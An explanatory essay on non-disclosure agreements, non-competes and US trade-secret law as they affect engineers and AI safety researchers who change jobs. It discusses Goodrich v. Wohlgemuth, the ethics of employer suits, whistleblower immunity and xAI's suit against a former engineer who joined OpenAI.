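# Non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret suits against engineers who change jobs: the ethics and the effect on AI safety researchers

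## What NDAs and trade-secret law let an employer do when an engineer leaves

Non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret suits are the main legal means by which companies keep their employees' knowledge from competitors or the public. Engineers who change jobs have faced them for decades, but the stakes are unusual at companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). This is because one person may be able to remember a method that took a great deal of computing to discover, and because some of the people who leave are safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm. A company has a fair complaint if a competitor gets its results simply by hiring the person who produced them. But the contract that guards against this can also discourage an engineer from taking the new job, or a researcher from warning anybody about what she saw.

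Most of the companies concerned are American, and many are in California, so US federal law and California law matter most.

### Four instruments

People tend to use "NDA" for anything a departing employee signs. It helps to keep four instruments apart, since each forbids a different act.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a person from revealing information the other party treats as confidential. Employees usually sign one when they join. What it covers depends on how the contract defines "confidential". That definition can include much that no court would call a trade secret, such as a release date or the news that managers cancelled a test.

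A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, whether or not the criticism reveals anything confidential. A former employee who has agreed to one may break it by calling the company reckless in an interview, even if every fact behind her opinion is already public. These clauses often appear in exit agreements, contracts in which a departing employee usually gives up legal claims and makes further promises in exchange for money or equity.

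A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a competitor for a set time after leaving. It doesn't restrict what the person can say. The pest-control company Rollins typically barred staff from working in pest control within 75 miles of one of its branches for two years after they left, according to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law.

The fourth instrument is the trade-secret claim, which does not require a contract. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. By statute, the owner can sue anyone who misappropriates it, including the engineer's new employer, even if that employer has no contract with the old one.

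Employers have an argument for wanting a non-compete on top of an NDA, because a new job is easier to detect than a breach of an NDA. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, quotes a fellow FTC commissioner, Mark Meador, who holds that non-competes can protect know-how that NDAs cannot easily protect, and can encourage colleagues to share what they know inside the firm. Meador's point about sharing is a good one, because a company that fears every departure has reason to isolate its teams from one another, which is bad for research of any kind. However, Ferguson found almost nothing to justify the non-competes at Rollins, where the supposedly proprietary methods were already on the internet.

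### What the owner of a secret has to prove, and what it can win

Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016 to let trade-secret owners bring their own civil suits under federal law. State trade-secret laws remain in force, and a company can sue under both. The federal provisions are in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, and a claim under them has three elements.

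The first is a secret, which can be almost any business, scientific or technical information, including methods and program code, that has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

The second is that the company took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, such as using passwords and restricting access. NDAs are the usual evidence of this, so a company has an honest reason to make everyone sign one, because it may lose trade-secret protection if it lets staff talk freely.

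Third, the employer must prove misappropriation. A person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through improper means, such as theft or bribery, or by disclosing or using it without consent in breach of a duty of secrecy. For employees, the issue is usually disclosure or use, because they learned the secret lawfully at work. A new employer is also liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the information came from someone who owed such a duty. A warning letter from the old employer can give it that reason. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful.

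This civil definition does not require the defendant to compete with the owner or make money, and publishing a secret counts as disclosure whatever the motive. The criminal offence is narrower. Under the U.S. Code, theft of a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, but the thief must intend to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that the owner will be injured. A researcher who published a technical secret purely to warn the public would probably not fit that offence well, though her conduct would fit the civil claim quite well.

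An owner who wins can get an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. The owner can also get damages for its actual loss and any further gain the defendant made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may add exemplary damages, meant as punishment, of up to twice the ordinary damages. A loss of $10 million can therefore become a judgment of $30 million, which is triple the ordinary damages, though descriptions of the Act sometimes call this doubling. In such cases the court may also award the owner's legal fees.

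A court can also award legal fees to a defendant who shows that the company brought its claim in bad faith. This gives engineers some protection against groundless suits, but an engineer has to pay for her defence until she wins, and then has to prove the bad faith. The owner of a trade secret has three years to sue from the day it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it.

In extraordinary circumstances, a judge may also order federal officers to seize property, such as a laptop, before its holder has heard of the case. The judge must find that the holder would evade an ordinary order, must normally hold a hearing within seven days, and must make the company post security against a wrongful seizure. These rules appear in the full text of the chapter, which is republished by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

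### A repository, a number and a hunch

Employees may lawfully take the general skill and knowledge they have learned to their next job. The federal Act has no clause on general skill and knowledge. Judges drew the line between skill and secret case by case, reasoning that people must be able to keep earning a living at what they are good at. That line can be hard to apply.

An engineer might leave an AI company with a copy of the code it uses to train its models, the memory of one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training begins, such as how much each training step changes the model), and a sense of which experiments tend to fail.

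The law on taking the repository is fairly clear. Code is on the Act's list of things that can be trade secrets, and if the engineer downloaded it on her way out, against the rules, she acquired it by improper means even if she never opens it. Some of the repository will be open-source software, which is public and therefore not a secret. The case is harder if she copied the code to her own machine months earlier, with permission and for work, and forgot about it. The Act's civil provisions cover acquisition by improper means, disclosure and use, but not merely still having the code. She may well be in breach of her contract, and she will have trouble persuading a court that she forgot, but she has a defence on the wording of the Act.

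It probably doesn't help a departing engineer that she has a hyperparameter only in her memory. The definition of a trade secret covers information "whether tangible or intangible, and whether or how stored", which is hard to read as an exception for memory. It matters more whether the number is a secret of any value. If a published paper gives the same figure, or if any competent team could find it in an afternoon of quick trials, it is generally known or readily ascertainable and she may use it. If it took the company months of computing to find, it may be a trade secret even though it is a single number. Her new colleagues may lawfully derive the value independently, but if she works alongside them, it is difficult to prove that nobody steered the search.

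An engineer's sense of which experiments fail is the hardest kind of knowledge to classify. The federal definition of a trade secret does not require that the information describe a success, and lawyers call knowledge of what fails "negative know-how". A written log of four hundred failed training runs could qualify, since a competitor who read it would save the cost of repeating them. Most lawyers would call the engineer's own judgement about what will fail general skill and knowledge. She draws it from the log, earlier jobs, papers and conversations, and cannot separate these sources. An order not to use it would force her to run experiments she expects to fail or to stop working in the field. The statute does not define the boundary between the log and her judgement, so it is unclear, for example, how to treat twenty failures she can recite from memory. No one can tell her with confidence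 in advance what she may use, and that uncertainty weighs more on her than on a company with a legal department.

### Orders that keep a person from a job

Some states accept a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which an employer can use when it has no evidence that a former engineer took or disclosed its secrets but fears that she will. The law firm Proskauer describes it as a substitute for proving misappropriation, in which the employer asks a court to keep her from a similar job at a direct competitor, arguing that she could not do that job without using those secrets.

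The leading case is PepsiCo v. Redmond, which a federal appeals court decided in 1995. William Redmond, a senior PepsiCo executive, accepted a job at Quaker Oats when the two companies were competing in the soft-drink market. According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin, PepsiCo sued on the theory that he could not help using what he knew. The court kept him out of the new job for several months. An order like this has the same effect on a worker as a non-compete clause, even if she never signed one.

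In 2002, California's Court of Appeal refused to follow courts that had inferred a threat to trade secrets from an employee's new job. The case involved J. Douglas Whyte, a sales vice-president who had left the lock maker Schlage for its competitor Kwikset. LexPlug's *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* summarizes the rule as requiring an employer who wants an injunction to present evidence of actual or threatened misappropriation, rather than rely on that inference.

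Congress took a position close to California's. An injunction under the federal Act may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship", and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". The injunction also may not conflict with a state law that prohibits restraints on lawful work. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, reads this as an outright rejection of inevitable disclosure in federal law, but points out that the doctrine survives in the states that had it. Mondaq's *How Far Can Employers Go To Protect Their Trade Secrets* notes that employers in those states have used it successfully to keep people from working for direct competitors.

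The federal limit also has a weakness. A judge with some evidence of a threat may let the engineer keep her job but bar her from one project. If she was hired for that project, she would still be paid but couldn't do the work she was hired for.

### California's ban on non-competes

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids every contract that restrains anyone from "a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind", with a few exceptions. The current text, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), includes an amendment in force since January 2024 that directs courts to read the ban broadly, in line with the state Supreme Court's 2008 decision in Edwards v. Arthur Andersen, so that even a narrowly drawn non-compete in an employment contract is void. The ban also covers contracts to which the restrained person is not a party, which seems to include agreements between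 companies not to hire each other's staff.

A companion provision, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* (Public.Law), took effect on the same day. It makes a void non-compete unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed it. An employer who tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee may sue. It is unclear how far California can apply the law to a contract made in another state, such as Texas. Fisher Phillips observed that a year after the provision took effect, no California appeal court had ruled on it.

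Mayer Brown's *Recent Developments In US Noncompete Law* (2026) describes a law against "stay-or-pay" terms, which make a worker owe the employer a debt or a penalty for leaving. The law applies to contracts made from January 2026, and workers can recover at least $5,000. Companies may still take back part of a signing bonus if they meet certain conditions.

Section 16600, California's ban on non-competes, does not prohibit NDAs or trade-secret suits as such. A California company that loses an engineer to a competitor cannot hold her to a non-compete, so a trade-secret claim is its strongest remaining legal option. This is probably one reason why disputes like those of xAI and Apple over engineers who joined OpenAI center on trade secrets. An NDA that covered the ordinary knowledge of a field would arguably be void under section 16600 to the extent that it stopped someone from working.

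Elsewhere, whether an employer can enforce a non-compete depends on the state. Colorado allows non-competes for highly paid workers when the clause protects trade secrets, according to Mayer Brown. Most AI engineers are paid enough for such a clause to bind them. Washington State will void all non-competes from 30 June 2027, including those signed earlier. Mondaq's *The Noncompete Map Is Splintering* adds that the new law also covers terms that make people forfeit pay or benefits for taking other lawful work.

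At the federal level, a court in Texas set aside the FTC's nationwide ban on non-competes, and the FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) removed it from the rulebook on 12 February 2026. The agency now challenges non-competes one company at a time. Bills to replace the ban are before Congress. Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026) announced one in September that would limit non-competes generally. McGreevy's *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push to overhaul* (2026) reported another in October that would ban them for workers earning under $100,000, a group that includes few AI engineers.

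### Telling the government

An employee who reports her company to the authorities may have to reveal a secret to do it. Section 1833(b) of the same chapter gives immunity from federal and state trade-secret law to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity applies even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The employee may also include the secret in a court filing under seal, and use it under seal in a suit against an employer who retaliated.

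Under the U.S. Code, employers must mention the immunity in any employee or contractor agreement that covers confidential information, or cite a policy there that explains how to report. A company that does neither cannot collect exemplary damages or legal fees from the person it failed to tell, though it can still sue for other remedies.

Section 1833(b) protects disclosures to officials and lawyers, but not to journalists or independent research organisations (non-profit or public bodies outside the AI developers that study AI risk and publish their findings). It also covers only liability under trade-secret law and doesn't mention contract. The fact that a company skipped a safety test is worth little to a competitor and may not be a trade secret, but it is very likely confidential under an NDA, so the employer could sue for breach of contract if an employee disclosed it. A court might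 well refuse, on grounds of public policy, to punish an employee for reporting a crime to the authorities, but the employee would be relying on that refusal rather than on section 1833(b).

The immunity also requires a suspected violation of law. A safety researcher might find that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons fail under light pressure, and that her company plans to release it regardless. If no law requires the safeguards to work or forbids the release, she has no violation to suspect. The immunity would then not apply if she took the technical details to an official, even if the danger is grave and she is discreet. How much the immunity protects therefore depends on what the law requires of AI developers. If a statute obliges a company to follow its own published safety plan, a breach of the plan is a violation, and the immunity covers a researcher who reports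 it to the official in the same way.

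## Goodrich v. Wohlgemuth and the moral argument about changing employers

A company can have a legal right to sue a former engineer and still be wrong to do so. Textbooks on engineering ethics often discuss this problem using a 1963 Ohio case, in which the B. F. Goodrich Company sued Donald Wohlgemuth, the manager of its spacesuit department, after he left for a competitor. The case is useful because both sides had reasonable arguments.

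### The spacesuit manager

According to Judge Doyle's opinion for the appeal court in *B. F. Goodrich Co. v. Wohlgemuth* (1963), Wohlgemuth had a chemistry degree and joined Goodrich's pressure-suit department in 1956. He rose from materials engineer to department head, and was eventually in technical charge of nearly all the company's spacesuit research. He approved or vetoed new designs and directed the writing of proposals, so he knew both his own results and his colleagues'.

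Goodrich had made pressure suits since 1934 and, with the US Navy, had developed the suits for the Mercury astronauts. Its competitor International Latex entered the field fourteen years after Goodrich, but in 1962 it won the work on the Apollo moon suit. According to Time's *Business Ethics*, a report from the time of the trial, Latex had underbid Goodrich. Shortly afterwards, Latex offered Wohlgemuth $13,700 a year, compared with the $10,600 Goodrich was paying him.

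A colleague at Goodrich objected that Wohlgemuth was taking away knowledge that belonged to the company, and that loyalty and ethics were involved. Wohlgemuth reportedly answered that "loyalty and ethics had their price" and that Latex was paying it. Asked whether he could do the new job without using Goodrich's proprietary information, he said that once he was on the Latex team he would expect to use everything he knew for its benefit. These remarks come from testimony about conversations at Goodrich, and the first may have been a sour joke, but they did him a great deal of harm in court.

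Goodrich asked for a permanent injunction barring Wohlgemuth from working on pressure suits or spacesuits for anyone else. It would also have barred him from disclosing anything about their design, manufacture or sale, and from consulting with outsiders about Goodrich's secrets, plans or suppliers, or about the materials it had used or rejected. He could not have contacted Goodrich's suit staff to get information or to persuade them to leave. The ban on suit work would have worked like a non-compete clause with no end date, which Wohlgemuth had apparently never signed.

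Goodrich conceded that Wohlgemuth had taken no papers, but its witnesses said that he had a prodigious memory. Latex brought an employee into court wearing a spacesuit the company had designed, to show that it didn't need Goodrich's secrets. Its lawyer also scoffed at the idea that Wohlgemuth was a key man, pointing out that he had earned less at Goodrich than the pay scale for some labor grades in his own division.

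The trial judge refused the injunction, although he thought Wohlgemuth would have the opportunity to disclose secrets at Latex. The appeal court heard the case afresh and found no evidence that Wohlgemuth had revealed anything, but it thought the circumstances of his hiring and his own remarks showed a substantial threat that he would. The judges held that his job at Goodrich itself created a duty of confidence, and that he had also promised confidentiality in writing. They therefore ordered an injunction against disclosure but let him keep his job at Latex, since he had "the right to take employment in a competitive business" and to use his experience there.

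This division seems fair to me in principle, but it was hard for Wohlgemuth to follow because Doyle's opinion did not list the secrets. If Latex proposed a sealing material that Goodrich had tried and rejected, Wohlgemuth would have had to decide whether advising against it was experience or disclosure, and a wrong guess could have violated the court order. I am also a little uncomfortable that the ruling relied on his remarks, since a more discreet man with the same knowledge and intentions might have escaped the order.

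Ohio courts later became more willing to bar people from taking jobs. *Trade Secrets*, a guide from the law firm network ALFA International, describes an Ohio appeals court ruling that accepted the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which Wohlgemuth might well have lost his job at Latex.

Baram (1968) treated such conflicts as a problem for managers as well as lawyers. The subtitle of his Harvard Business Review article *Trade secrets*, "What price loyalty?", recalls Wohlgemuth's remark. Baram thought that high turnover among research staff threatened companies' reliance on secrecy, and that it was important to protect both the company's secrets and the key employee's right to leave. He offered companies a five-step management approach. Looking at management first has some merit. Goodrich had given Wohlgemuth fifteen raises and Latex could still offer him 29% more, so paying him another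 $3,100 a year might have been the cheapest way for Goodrich to protect its secrets.

### The employer's case

Goodrich's lawyer argued that the company had taught Wohlgemuth whatever he knew about pressure suits, and that Latex wanted him for that knowledge. If this means that whoever pays for knowledge owns it, the argument goes too far. Every employer pays people while they learn, so by that reasoning Goodrich would own Wohlgemuth's feel for rubber as well as its formulas, and a hospital would own its surgeons' skill. A company has a much better claim to the results of a particular experiment it paid for, because it chose the experiment and bore the cost if it failed.

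Even then, "ownership" is an awkward word. The philosopher Edwin Hettinger pointed out in 1989 that ideas are non-exclusive, so if Latex copies a glove joint, Goodrich still has it. He concluded that anyone who wants exclusive rights in an idea has to justify them. The business ethicist Lynn Sharp Paine answered him in 1991 without defending trade secrets as property. She argued that people have a right to decide who first hears their ideas, and that the law should therefore look at how one party got an idea from another. C4SIF's *Hettinger v. Paine* (2022), a post on a website critical of intellectual property, describes the exchange.

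Risch observes in *Property as a potential justification* that for many people, calling secrets property settles whether the law should protect them, while others wonder why the label matters. I think the doubters are right, because calling the glove joint property doesn't settle what Wohlgemuth may do with the skill he gained by working on it.

Goodrich had a stronger argument based on Wohlgemuth's promise. When Wohlgemuth came back from the Army, he signed a contract to keep the company's information confidential, even after he left the company. Paine's moral reason for protecting such confidences was that if people could not tell an idea to a few colleagues without losing control of it, they would share less, and joint work would suffer. She also thought a person can take on a duty of confidence without signing anything, by entering a relationship in which people normally expect confidentiality.

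Saunders (2006), in *The Law and Ethics of Trade Secrets*, tests this with an invented case. Jeremy Hart, a software engineer, leaves Citadel for its largest competitor, Northwell. He never signed an NDA, but Citadel's managers had reminded staff several times not to discuss their work outside the company. Hart keeps his notes and eventually gives them to his new supervisor. On Paine's view he has done wrong, and I find it hard to disagree.

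However, Wohlgemuth promised only to keep Goodrich's secrets. He did not promise to stay at the company or to keep out of the industry, so his promise supports the order that Goodrich got but not the lifetime ban it also wanted.

Paine also argued that getting a method through deceit or a breach of confidence is unfair competition, because the company doesn't have to recover the cost of developing it and so can undersell the one that did the work. The appeal court invoked "commercial morality", and Saunders quotes the US Supreme Court making a similar point. But hiring someone is not in itself an unfair way to compete, and offering higher pay is an ordinary way to recruit. Latex had already won the Apollo work when it hired Wohlgemuth, so it is hard to attribute its low bid to his knowledge.

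Hiring someone becomes unfair when the company does it to extract what he has promised to keep secret. In Saunders's story, Hart's new supervisor suggests that Hart could earn a large bonus by sharing the notes. When Hart resists, the supervisor warns him that he won't get far at Northwell if he still feels obligated to Citadel. Hart did wrong, but the supervisor arguably did worse, and a suit against Hart alone would not hold the supervisor responsible.

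The employer's last argument is that companies will not pay for research if departing employees can take the results with them. Du Pont was making this argument in another suit at the same time as Goodrich's. It had spent $15 million developing a process for making a paint pigment, and it argued that the engineer Donald Hirsch could not work for its competitor American Potash without giving the process away. American Potash replied that it already had the know-how from a British firm and had hired Hirsch for his experience. Time noted that patents often could not replace secrecy, because companies could not patent much of the research they did under government contract, and technology often moved faster than the patent office.

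Lemley (2015), a law professor at Stanford, finds none of the traditional theories of trade-secret law entirely persuasive. He thinks the law is best justified as a form of intellectual property, a justification that includes the incentive to invent. He also cites Robert Bone, who doubts the need for a separate law of trade secrets, since older doctrines such as contract could serve the same purpose.

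Hettinger accepted the incentive argument too, but he thought it counted against trade secrecy. If the purpose of these rights is to get knowledge made and used, he argued, trade secrecy serves it badly because it keeps knowledge hidden. He suggested considering the abolition of most trade secrets and relying more on patents, which require publication. Paine replied that companies would not become more open if the law stopped protecting their secrets. They would spend more on security, restrict what each employee could see, and hire friends and relatives they trusted, at the expense of applicants without connections.

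That is a guess about behavior, but it is plausible enough to persuade me that there should be some protection. But Eugene Jennings, a professor who studied executives' careers, claims in Time's *Management* that a secret stays secret for only "a year or so". This can't be true of every secret, but where it is roughly true, the incentive argument doesn't support a permanent ban.

Paine's theory also has a gap, because it starts from a person with private thoughts and Goodrich is a company. Paine saw this and asked whether it matters if the owner of a secret is a two-person firm or a corporation with 100,000 employees. Her answer relied mostly on what would happen to trust and hiring if secrets had no protection. She added that small firms need protection too, because a venture capitalist who learned three bakers' cookie recipe could otherwise sell it to a multinational and leave the bakers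 with nothing.

The philosopher Sissela Bok, who discussed corporate secrecy in her early-1980s book *Secrets*, gave more weight to power. She thought that individuals need some control over what they keep secret, but that secrecy requires more justification when the people keeping the secrets have power over others. Under her view, Goodrich could keep its formulas secret but would have to justify each restriction it put on Wohlgemuth.

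### The employee's case

Wohlgemuth had spent almost his whole career on pressure suits, and presumably few companies made them. If Goodrich had won everything it asked for, he could have used his main skill only at Goodrich, which could then have paid him what it liked. This strongly supports the court's decision to let him take the job.

Goodrich could have answered that a chemist can work on other products, and that freedom to change jobs has never included freedom to take the last employer's secrets. The point about secrets is right, but whether it is reasonable to make him work on other products depends on how long the restriction lasts and how much he is paid during it. Many engineers could accept six months on something else at full pay. In 1944, according to Time, a New York court let a Fairchild aircraft vice-president change companies but barred him for five years from anything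 even remotely linked to a secret process for cooling engines. Five years is a large part of a career, and Goodrich wanted a ban for life.

The employee can also argue that his skill is part of him. At Northwell, Hart runs into some problems he already solved at Citadel. When his new colleagues choose a worse approach, he often steers them to the solution he knows. His duty is unclear even before he hands over any notes, because he can't forget the answer, and he cheats his new employer if he stays silent while his team wastes a month.

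Citadel's best answer is that he could tell his supervisor he can't advise on those questions, as a judge steps aside from a case involving a relative. I think this works when the overlap is small. Wohlgemuth's new job overlapped with his old one almost completely, so stepping aside would have meant not doing the job.

*Trade Secrets and the Skilled Employee in the Computer Industry*, a law-review note, goes further and argues that key employees who move within an industry inevitably reveal things they learned in earlier jobs, some of which may be trade secrets. If that is true, a rule that prevented every disclosure would also prevent these employees from moving within their industry. Anyone who believes in the right to change jobs then has to accept some disclosure, and the remaining disagreement is over how much to allow.

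Paine's theory supports the employee more than she seems to have intended. She ties ideas to the people who originate them, and in a company laboratory those people are employees. Wohlgemuth belonged to the teams that created many of the secrets at issue. Goodrich could fairly reply that this work was shared, and that as manager Wohlgemuth also knew results to which he had contributed nothing. He could hardly call another chemist's formula part of his personality. The argument therefore gives him a good claim to his own judgement and habits of work, but a poor one to what he read in colleagues' reports.

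Wohlgemuth signed a contract with a confidentiality clause, but new employees usually can't strike out such a clause and keep the offer. They also can't know what they will learn over the next six years, or how much of their industry the clause might later keep them from working in. A company could answer that Wohlgemuth had some bargaining power, since he had received fifteen raises and had a competing offer. More importantly, the basic duty of confidence doesn't depend on bargaining, since Hart signed nothing and still owed Citadel some duty of confidence. Unequal power is a better objection to what companies add to that duty, such as a definition of "confidential" that includes everything, or a ban on later work. The objection is stronger still when every employer in an industry uses the same terms, because the employee then can't get better ones elsewhere.

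Finally, the public gains when useful knowledge spreads, although how much it gains is a question for economists. Britain once forbade its textile workers to leave the country, and those who did could lose their property and citizenship. In 1789 Samuel Slater memorized the designs of its cotton-spinning machinery, left in disguise, and went on to found the textile industry of New England. Few people today would defend the British policy, but Goodrich's argument against Wohlgemuth could also have been made against Slater.

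Paine replied that knowledge spreads without anyone breaking a confidence, because competitors may lawfully take products apart or make the same discovery themselves. This is a good reply for products on open sale, but it is weaker for a spacesuit made for a single government customer, since a competitor might never get one to take apart.

Goodrich also told the court that if a tiny part of a space suit failed, the wearer would probably die. It said this to show how much careful work had gone into its secrets, but the same fact is a reason to disclose some of them. Suppose Goodrich knew that a certain seal cracked in the cold, and Latex was about to use that seal. An astronaut's life might then depend on whether Wohlgemuth felt free to speak. Bok held that the usual reasons for confidentiality, such as respect for persons and their relationships, cannot justify a silence that exposes innocent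 people to serious harm. A duty to warn would cover the cracking seal but would not entitle Latex to the rest of the suit's design.

### What the professional codes ask of engineers

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is the most explicit about former employers. It forbids engineers to disclose, without consent, confidential information about the business affairs or technical processes of any present or former employer, and it sets no time limit.

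Today's code also has a stricter rule, that engineers need the consent of all interested parties before they arrange new employment in connection with a specific project on which they have gained particular and specialized knowledge. Goodrich had bid for the Apollo suit, and Wohlgemuth directed the company's proposal writing. If he had worked on that bid, the code might have required him to get Goodrich's consent before joining Latex to work on the same suit, which is more than the court demanded. That would let the old employer veto the move, and I doubt it is a good rule when the engineer has only a few possible employers.

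The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, includes trade secrets in what its members should keep confidential. It makes an exception for evidence that someone has broken the law, an organization's rules or the code, which members should disclose only to appropriate authorities. The code has no separate rule for former employers, but nothing in its wording suggests that the duty ends with the job.

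The code of ethics of IEEE, an engineering society, has no clause on an employer's secrets. Members promise to put public safety first, to disclose dangers promptly, and not to harm other people's employment through false or malicious actions. A member who helped a company bring a groundless suit against a former colleague would arguably break that last promise.

The NSPE and ACM codes support the argument from promise and confidence. None of the three codes helps much with Hart's difficulty at Northwell, because none explains how to tell a secret from a skill. The codes also apply to individual engineers, but executives and lawyers usually decide whether to sue.

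### Suing one person to deter others

A company that sues a former engineer often hopes that the rest of its staff will notice. This isn't wrong in itself, since courts enforce promises partly so that other people will keep theirs. But the company may only discourage employees from disclosing secrets, which they have no right to do, and not from exercising their right to leave.

A lawsuit can discourage engineers from changing jobs as well as from disclosing secrets, so it helps to look at what the company asks for. C. Lester Hogan left Motorola in 1968 to become president of its competitor Fairchild Camera & Instrument, and seven colleagues went with him. Time reports that Motorola, worried about its trade secrets, sued for damages and also asked the court to stop Fairchild from hiring any more Motorola employees. Such an order would have kept even an employee who knew nothing confidential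 from taking a job at Fairchild, so it would have helped Motorola keep its staff as well as its secrets.

A company's claim is well founded when it can name the secret and has evidence of a breach or a real threat of one. The arguments from promise and fair competition support such a suit, as does the argument about research if the secret was costly to develop. The company may welcome the effect on other staff, but it should ask for no more than it needs to protect the secret. By this standard, Goodrich was right to seek an order against disclosure but wrong to seek the lifetime ban.

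The same goes for threats. In the teaching case *Venture Capital for Rubbernex (2013)*, Kleinig resigns from a company called Globe. At his exit interview, his supervisor and a company lawyer tell him that he will face a massive lawsuit if he uses Globe's trade secrets at another company. Taken literally, this is a fair warning, because he can avoid the lawsuit by not using the secrets. But if nobody tells him which parts of his knowledge Globe considers secret, he may well conclude that he is safe only if he stays out of the industry. A company that wants to deter only misuse should be willing to tell him what it considers secret, as specifically as it can without giving him a new list of secrets to take with him.

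Bringing a weak claim because of what the suit will cost the defendant is much harder to defend. Suppose a suit would cost the company $300,000 and has a 5% chance of winning $1 million. The expected return is $50,000, so a company that files anyway is paying $250,000 for something else. If the claim were strong and the sum at stake small, the company could be suing on principle. With a 5% chance of winning, it is more likely suing to burden the engineer with legal bills and to let his former colleagues see that happen.

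The arguments from payment, promise and fair competition do not justify a suit like this, because the company has no good reason to think that the engineer took anything or broke his word. The argument about research is a weak defense too. A few unjust suits might make everybody more careful with real secrets, but each would punish one person for what others might do, and would deter people from lawful job changes as well as unlawful disclosures.

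Companies have a serious reply, which is that they often can't tell how strong a claim is when they file it. The evidence may be on the engineer's laptop or the new employer's servers, and they may need a court's help to see it. So a claim that fails was not necessarily dishonest. Aero, for example, may have been sincere when it sought an injunction against a former employee, Tartar, in an Ohio case described in Littler's *Competition from Former Employees*. The courts refused, partly because Aero had not identified any specific secrets that he had misappropriated or could have used to its detriment.

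I would judge a company's good faith by whether it asked for its files back and a written assurance before suing, said what it thought the engineer had taken, and dropped the claim when the evidence failed to appear. A company that keeps litigating at full expense after that can no longer claim to be unsure.

A company can also discourage people from leaving by putting a term in their contracts that it knows no court will enforce, such as a non-compete clause for an engineer in California. The clause can deter her from leaving only if she believes it might bind her, so the company is relying on her ignorance. People can be morally bound by promises that no court would enforce, and an engineer who freely agreed to a short, paid break between jobs might owe it to her employer to take one. But the company can't appeal to her promise if it let her think it could sue her for refusing, because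 it misled her about what she was agreeing to.

Unequal bargaining power makes this worse, because the company's lawyers know the clause is void and the engineer probably doesn't. A judge can throw out a groundless lawsuit but may never see a void clause, because the engineer turns down the other job. The usual excuse is that the company uses one contract in many states and the clause is valid in some of them. That may excuse a careless company, but one that knows about the problem could add a sentence saying that the clause does not apply in California.

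## The xAI and Apple suits over engineers who joined OpenAI

The best-known earlier case is Waymo v. Uber. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued the ride-hailing company Uber in February 2017. It alleged that one of its engineers, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving to found a self-driving truck company, which Uber then bought. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential technology. Uber had fired Levandowski in 2017. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of stealing a trade secret and received an 18-month prison sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun serving it.

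xAI and Apple have since brought similar suits over people who left for OpenAI. Both accused former employees of taking files, and both tried to hold OpenAI responsible as well. xAI failed to do so. Apple has got further, largely because it could point to things that OpenAI's own managers allegedly did.

### xAI v. Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he helped develop and train Grok, the company's AI model, and worked on components across all of its technology. xAI sued him on 28 August 2025 for trade-secret misappropriation, breach of contract, fraud and violating a California law on computer access.

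xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage that he controlled. It says he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide what he had done. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate confirming that he had returned everything.

xAI also drew attention to his share sales. It had arranged for buyers to take about $4.7 million of his stock in June and another $2.2 million in July, and the second payment reached him on the day of the alleged copying. The timing looks bad, but anyone planning to leave a private company has an ordinary reason to sell shares while the company is still willing to find a buyer. The sales may say something about when he decided to go. They are not evidence that he took anything.

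Li's alleged admission is much stronger evidence. According to xAI's allegations, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the company noticed the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs and demanded the files back. Li hired a criminal defence lawyer and met xAI on 14 and 15 August. With the lawyer present, he allegedly admitted in a handwritten note that he had taken the material and tried to hide it. He then gave xAI devices to search, but xAI says he had changed the password to an important account on 11 August and had not told it about some other accounts. Li, who may face prosecution and so has good reason to say nothing, did not respond to Bloomberg Law's request for comment.

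If this account is accurate, xAI had a well-founded claim against Li, and it asked for its files before it went to court.

On 2 September Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order, which is meant to prevent harm until the court can hold a fuller hearing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that Lin would issue the order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. Lin allowed Fifth Amendment objections to those parts.

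The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. He had seven days to answer xAI's written questions under oath and ten to sit for a deposition, where xAI's lawyers would question him. Until xAI confirmed that all its information was gone, he could not hold any role involving generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor. He also could not communicate about generative AI with any employee, supplier, consultant or customer of those companies.

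Read literally, the ban on communication stopped an AI researcher from discussing his own field with anybody who paid for ChatGPT. Lin also banned him from using "Confidential Information" as his xAI contract defined it, which includes know-how, ideas and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. While the order lasted, the court was therefore enforcing a definition a good deal wider than that of a trade secret.

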